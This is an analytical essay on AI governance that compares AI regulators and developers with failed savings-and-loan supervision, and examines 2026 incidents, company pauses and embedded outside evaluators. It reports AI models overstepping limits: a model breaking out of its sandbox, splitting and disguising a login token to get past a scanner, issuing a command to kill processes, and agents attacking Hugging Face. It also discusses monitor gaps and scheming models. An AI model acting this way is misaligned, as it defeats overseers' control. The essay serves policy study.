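The examiners' checklist may be less of a problem for control failures than for other new dangers. The EU's code of practice lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess. Even so, a developer could test for it thoroughly before release and miss what its agents were doing on an internal network.

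However, a legislature can limit what a regulator sees. If it requires companies to report only incidents in which people have already been hurt, the regulator will not learn of many other failures. The legislature may do this because it does not understand the subject, wants to limit paperwork, or would rather not know, but the regulator is equally uninformed in each case. The FSLIC was short of money partly because of Congress's choices, so a supervisor can be unable to act because a legislature is unwilling to equip it. AI regulators could end up in the same position without ever concealing a failure.

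### A loss with no insurer

One of the FSLIC's strongest motives for delay was that closing the imaginary thrift would have required it to cover the shortfall and report the loss. The four AI bodies do not have this motive, because none of them insures anyone against losses from an AI system getting out of control. The EU AI Office, for example, can demand the withdrawal of a model without affecting its own accounts.

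If the model were withdrawn, the businesses that use it would still lose money, and they would complain the same week. The people the withdrawal protected might never know they had been in danger. As in bank supervision, the harm from acting is therefore obvious while the harm from waiting is hidden, even though the harm from acting falls on different people.

AI also has no insurer that must eventually pay for failures. The FSLIC's insolvency eventually pushed Congress to act. If an AI regulator ignores a control failure, no public fund runs down. Any damage falls on the people the failure affects, and some of them may not know what caused it.

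A compulsory insurance fund paid for by AI developers would create such an account, but it would also give the fund's officials a reason to deny that it was short. Kane suggested making deposit insurers publish estimates of the market value of their business, including losses they had not yet paid. This would be much harder for AI, which has nothing like a bank's ledger.

### What governments did in 2026

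Some officials may have begun asking questions before a disaster forced them to. On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the FTC did better than Ohio's officials, who did not intervene at Home State until savers were queuing outside.

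The FTC may not finish its inquiry. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the rule that had stopped presidents from dismissing FTC commissioners without good cause. Tarullo expects presidential control to weaken bank supervision, because elected politicians tend to value growth now over stability later. The same reasoning applies to the FTC's inquiry. On 29 September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

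On the same day, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it is uncomfortably similar to the agreements that Home State signed and ignored. But Ohio's officials chose not to use binding powers they already had, whereas the White House had no comparable law to apply. The auditors may also find things that the government could not have found by itself. How much that helps will depend largely on whether they report to anyone outside the company.

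State bank examiners were more lenient than federal ones, but the states do not fit this pattern in AI. California has the most to lose if AI companies leave or shrink, yet its governor proposed stricter rules in November, while the federal government relied on a voluntary accord. This need not contradict Agarwal and colleagues, who connected leniency with the weight that examiners gave to the local economy. A national government competing with China may give similar weight to its AI industry.

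Companies can still try to weaken the governor's proposals in the legislature. The British government has not yet made similar proposals. Its September update on AI listed no bill to regulate the most advanced models, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation and a single regulator. Until such a law passes, the AI Security Institute can find that a model is dangerous but cannot order anyone to withdraw it.

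The European Commission has the strongest powers of the four. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself, and require changes or a withdrawal. Its new power to impose fines also covers companies that refuse a request for information or answer it falsely. In the wiki case, the Commission could ask OpenAI when it first knew about its agents' activity and check the answer against internal records. But it can ask privately, so a lack of public action does not prove that it has failed to ask. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the Commission's silence about when OpenAI's wiki report arrived protects an investigation or spares OpenAI embarrassment.

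## Whether AI developers would overlook their own failures

A developer can usually see a control failure before any regulator can ask about it. Regulators had little evidence of such failures in 2026, so much depends on how developers respond to early signs. Thrift owners are an imperfect guide to how developers will respond, because a leading AI company has far more to lose than they did.

### What each has to lose

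The owners of the imaginary thrift have nothing left to lose, so they have a strong reason to gamble at the FSLIC's expense. A developer worth $1 trillion has no such insurer. Its shareholders pay for the first damage its systems do, which gives the company a reason to face its failures early. But they cannot lose more than the company is worth, and other people bear any harm beyond that, so the incentive is weakest for the largest harms.

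Suppose a developer sees signs that a system has broken its limits. Stopping to investigate costs c. Carrying on brings a chance p of a disaster that stopping would have prevented, and that would wipe out the company's whole value, V. A developer that cares only about its shareholders stops if:

p × V > c, which is the same as p > c / V

With some invented figures, the rule gives very different answers for different companies.

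| Who decides | Value at stake | Cost of stopping | Stops if the chance of disaster exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | $1,000bn | $10bn | 1% |
| The same developer, if a rival would overtake it | $1,000bn | $100bn | 10% |
| Struggling developer | $20bn | $10bn | 50% |
| Owner of an insolvent thrift | $0 | Any amount | Never stops |
| The public, if the disaster would cost $20,000bn in all | $20,000bn | $10bn | 0.05% |

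The thrift owner is the extreme case, in which V is zero and no danger is great enough to justify stopping. A developer that is running out of money is close to this case, so it may be more likely than a rich one to overlook its failures. Even the leading developer continues at any chance between 0.05% and 1%, where the public would want it to stop. The rule leaves out conscience, which may matter a lot in companies whose founders say they fear the technology.

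Developers also have an advantage over thrift owners because they can often repair what they find. An owner who learned the true value of his mortgages could do nothing about interest rates, whereas a developer that finds a fault can retrain the model or restrict its access, and will probably end up with a better product. This gives developers a good reason to look for failures but little reason to disclose them.

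### Reasons to look away

Competition discourages companies from pausing. A company that pauses for a month loses more than a month's work if customers leave for a rival and stay there. Executives may also believe that their own company is more careful than the others. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, discusses a list of complaints about Anthropic drawn up by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One item is the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Someone who believes this will see a pause as a loss for safety as well as for shareholders, so even a well-intentioned executive may still decide against one.

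A stock-market listing can make it more expensive to admit a failure. Anthropic had filed its prospectus with the American securities regulator by late October 2026, and people expected OpenAI to list too. An employee with $5m of shares would lose $1m on the day an admission cut the share price by a fifth. But a company that misleads its investors can face lawsuits when the truth comes out. If admitting a failure would cost $50bn and a failed cover-up would cost $150bn, concealment has the lower expected cost only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. A listing could therefore encourage either silence or candour, depending on how good outsiders are at finding failures.

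Staff can also get used to anomalies without anyone intending to hide them. Suppose a monitoring system raises 1,000 alerts a month and five are serious. A reviewer who dismisses every alert will be right 99.5% of the time, and will learn to treat alerts as unimportant. OpenAI's on-call staff may have been in this position when they let a test continue on 27 June, but no public evidence settles whether they were.

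Who bears the burden of proof also matters. In 2025, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, complained that a company post leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's newer 30-minute pause rule reverses that burden, but only for the most severe alerts.

In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and their strength will depend largely on how the state counted the incidents.

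### Whether a caught model stays in use

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that a developer might keep using a model even after catching it trying to escape. This fits the rule above, because the more work a model does for its developer, the more the developer loses by switching it off.

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* considers the opposite possibility, a "catch-then-shut-down" policy under which a developer stops using any model it catches trying to escape. It says that developers might plausibly adopt this policy, and that it may sound like an absurdly weak thing to ask of them. But Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* recommends preparing for developers that knowingly deploy models scheming against them. It adds that such a developer might at least devote far more of its resources to reducing the risk.

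A developer that takes one copy's escape attempt seriously also has to suspect every other copy of the model it runs, whereas a thrift could write off one bad loan and keep the rest. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that probably less than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so a second employee who reviews a suspicious request is probably honest. Copies of one AI model, however, are likely to be either all scheming or all innocent.

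OpenAI's experience with a model built to work alone for very long periods is a partial test of whether developers would overlook their own failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two failures during limited internal use. In one, staff had told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted to GitHub. In the other, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when it needed the token. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

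OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model could reach on its machine, but the command timed out before it could run.

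Shlegeris's prediction was therefore about half right in this case. OpenAI stopped using the model, but only until it had a repair it trusted. The new monitor can pause a session, but the user, who wants the work finished, then decides whether to continue. Redwood's point about resources held up better. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its wider monitoring system, introduced after the Hugging Face break-in, uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors.

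The test was also fairly easy, because the model was in limited use when OpenAI withdrew it and seems to have been trying to finish its tasks rather than escape from OpenAI for its own purposes. Shlegeris's warning matters most for a model that a company can hardly do without.

OpenAI published its account on 20 July, saying it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, it found Hugging Face login credentials among the files of other agents, which were apparently running on a different model. A company can deal properly with one failure while missing a worse one elsewhere in its systems.

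### Changes to the companies' own rules

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets for itself. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

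The old pledge resembled the 1991 banking act's automatic triggers, except that Anthropic could repeal it. The change may have made the policy more honest, because a promise that a company would break under pressure means little. But it also removed a point at which someone inside the company could have said that the rules required a halt. Anthropic made the change because of competition, which is consistent with the second row of the table.

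Calvin's list also includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the cases of Claude hacking outside organisations were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Somebody had set the tests up wrongly, but a model that attacks real organisations when a test is misconfigured has still gone beyond its limits. Blaming the set-up makes a control failure look like an ordinary bug. Anthropic later walked the letter back, which counts in its favour.

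Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with his own list, which included delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological requests very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost the company a lot, although he thinks other considerations forced some of them. They are good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence about how it treats its own mistakes, because most of these choices concern what other people might do with its models.

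At OpenAI, the dispute is about who would raise the alarm. The Financial Times reported in August that at the end of July the company had closed its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that the two accounts agree about most of the arrangement and differ largely over what to call it.

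There is a reasonable case for the change, since specialists who work beside engineers may spot trouble sooner than a central team, and warnings sent to a central team can go unread. But a single team with a public name is easier to hold responsible if a warning is lost. OpenAI had also dissolved two earlier safety teams, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported early in 2026 that it had moved the seven members of a third group to other work. That group promoted the company's stated mission, so its loss probably matters less for catching failures.

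OpenAI still has a written commitment, made in September, to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard if going ahead poses an unacceptable risk. The company itself decides what risk is unacceptable, so its past actions are the best guide to how it will apply the commitment.

### Pauses before and after exposure

A company that pauses after newspapers report a failure may only be limiting the damage to its reputation. The test of whether it will recognise a failure willingly is how it handled failures that no outsider knew about.

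| Step in 2026 | When it began | What outsiders knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws its long-running model | Several weeks or more before 20 July | They could see the GitHub post, but apparently not that the model had broken out to make it |
| OpenAI shuts down a service used for training | 20 July | Hugging Face had announced the attack but not who was behind it |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Between late July and mid-August | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |
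| OpenAI restricts work on Astra | 7 August | The July attack, but little about Astra's abilities |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and riskier training | Unclear; announced by 31 August | Anthropic's own breaches, by the time of the announcement |
| OpenAI pauses its most advanced training for 11 days | About 20 September | Apparently nothing about the incident that OpenAI gives as the cause |
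| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | Apparently nothing until a newspaper reported it |

The withdrawal of the long-running model is the only clean case, because it came before the summer's scandals and the only outside trace was a GitHub post that OpenAI quickly closed. Other participants in the benchmark copied the model's method, and six later record entries cite the post, but nothing suggests that they knew how the post had got there. OpenAI told the public only after it had restored access. It did much better than a thrift owner would have, but anyone outside the company whom the model might have harmed would have learned of the danger only after it had passed.

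The shutdown of 20 July is harder to classify. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI switched the service off after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The public did not yet know whose agents they were, but Hugging Face was already investigating, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its part secret.

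The August pause is less informative. It came after the Hugging Face attack had become public, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. The company stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products, and it gave no cost figure to compare with the invented ones in the table.

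The restrictions on Astra came from OpenAI's own evidence that the model might have reached its highest level of cyber capability, and outsiders could hardly have known this. But OpenAI was reporting what the model might be able to do, not admitting that the model had broken its limits. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI had upgraded the systems they ran on.

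Anthropic's halt is difficult to date. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that it stopped external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic had disclosed its models' breaches a month earlier, after OpenAI's disclosure, so the halt probably doesn't show what it would do unobserved.

OpenAI's conduct in September looks better. By its own account, an agent got outside its network limits on 20 September, and the company paused training before it told anyone. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the pause to earlier incidents that OpenAI had just disclosed. If OpenAI's account is right, it recognised this failure without having to be exposed first. But senators and state attorneys general were already asking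 questions by then, so hiding another incident would have been risky.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the same pattern. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Giving up a planned release costs far more than withdrawing a research model, so this may be the strongest sign that OpenAI will accept a real loss. In August, TNW had written that the test would be whether OpenAI announced its next pause or someone else discovered it. OpenAI announced the September pause itself, but the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from the Wall Street Journal.

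Nearly all of this rests on what the companies said about themselves. An outsider can confirm that OpenAI announced a pause, but not that the training stopped or when it restarted. OpenAI resumed on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone who relied on its public statements would have thought its most advanced training was still on hold.

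During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its own closed environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found before it resumed training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

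Even a developer willing to recognise its failures can miss those that its monitoring does not capture. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot outside review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

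### Whether the outside evaluators arrived

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of finished models are not enough. The Hugging Face break-in came from a model still in development, long before outsiders usually test. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can inspect by questioning the model. Apollo wants to do this kind of work itself, but its argument holds up even if readers don't take Apollo's word for it.

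Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of the three planned tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

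These terms seem to have required some bargaining. CNA cites an earlier Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. That fear may be genuine, but a company with something to hide would ask for the same control.

Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners works against the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says big banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, while six people will struggle just to read what Anthropic produces. He is right that big banks get more than six examiners.

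An outside reader can find things that the public version of a report leaves out. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version, where it called it plausible that it had already exceeded that factor. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording is the kind of choice that thrift accountants made, in which a statement satisfies the rules but leaves the reader with too favourable an impression. However, 1.97 is indeed less than two, and the wording is not a control failure.

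OpenAI brought in outside evaluators a month later, on tighter terms. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research and two other research groups, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will check whether OpenAI's own alignment tests miss anything. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

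Apollo's stay is only four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a visit of only six weeks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but these details come from the published terms.

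Mother Jones also reports that investigators had little time after the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site over three visits. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one investigator later described as often wrong or overconfident. A longer stay would help if the assessors could see the right records.

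Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who traced the wiki incident, objects that none of the new assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She told MPR News (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without prior approval. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to talk to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

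In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not meet the pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September. That seems right. The assessors may well find faults in OpenAI's models and monitors that its own staff have missed. They are less able to learn whether staff saw a warning and did not act on it, because the people who know may need OpenAI's permission to tell them.
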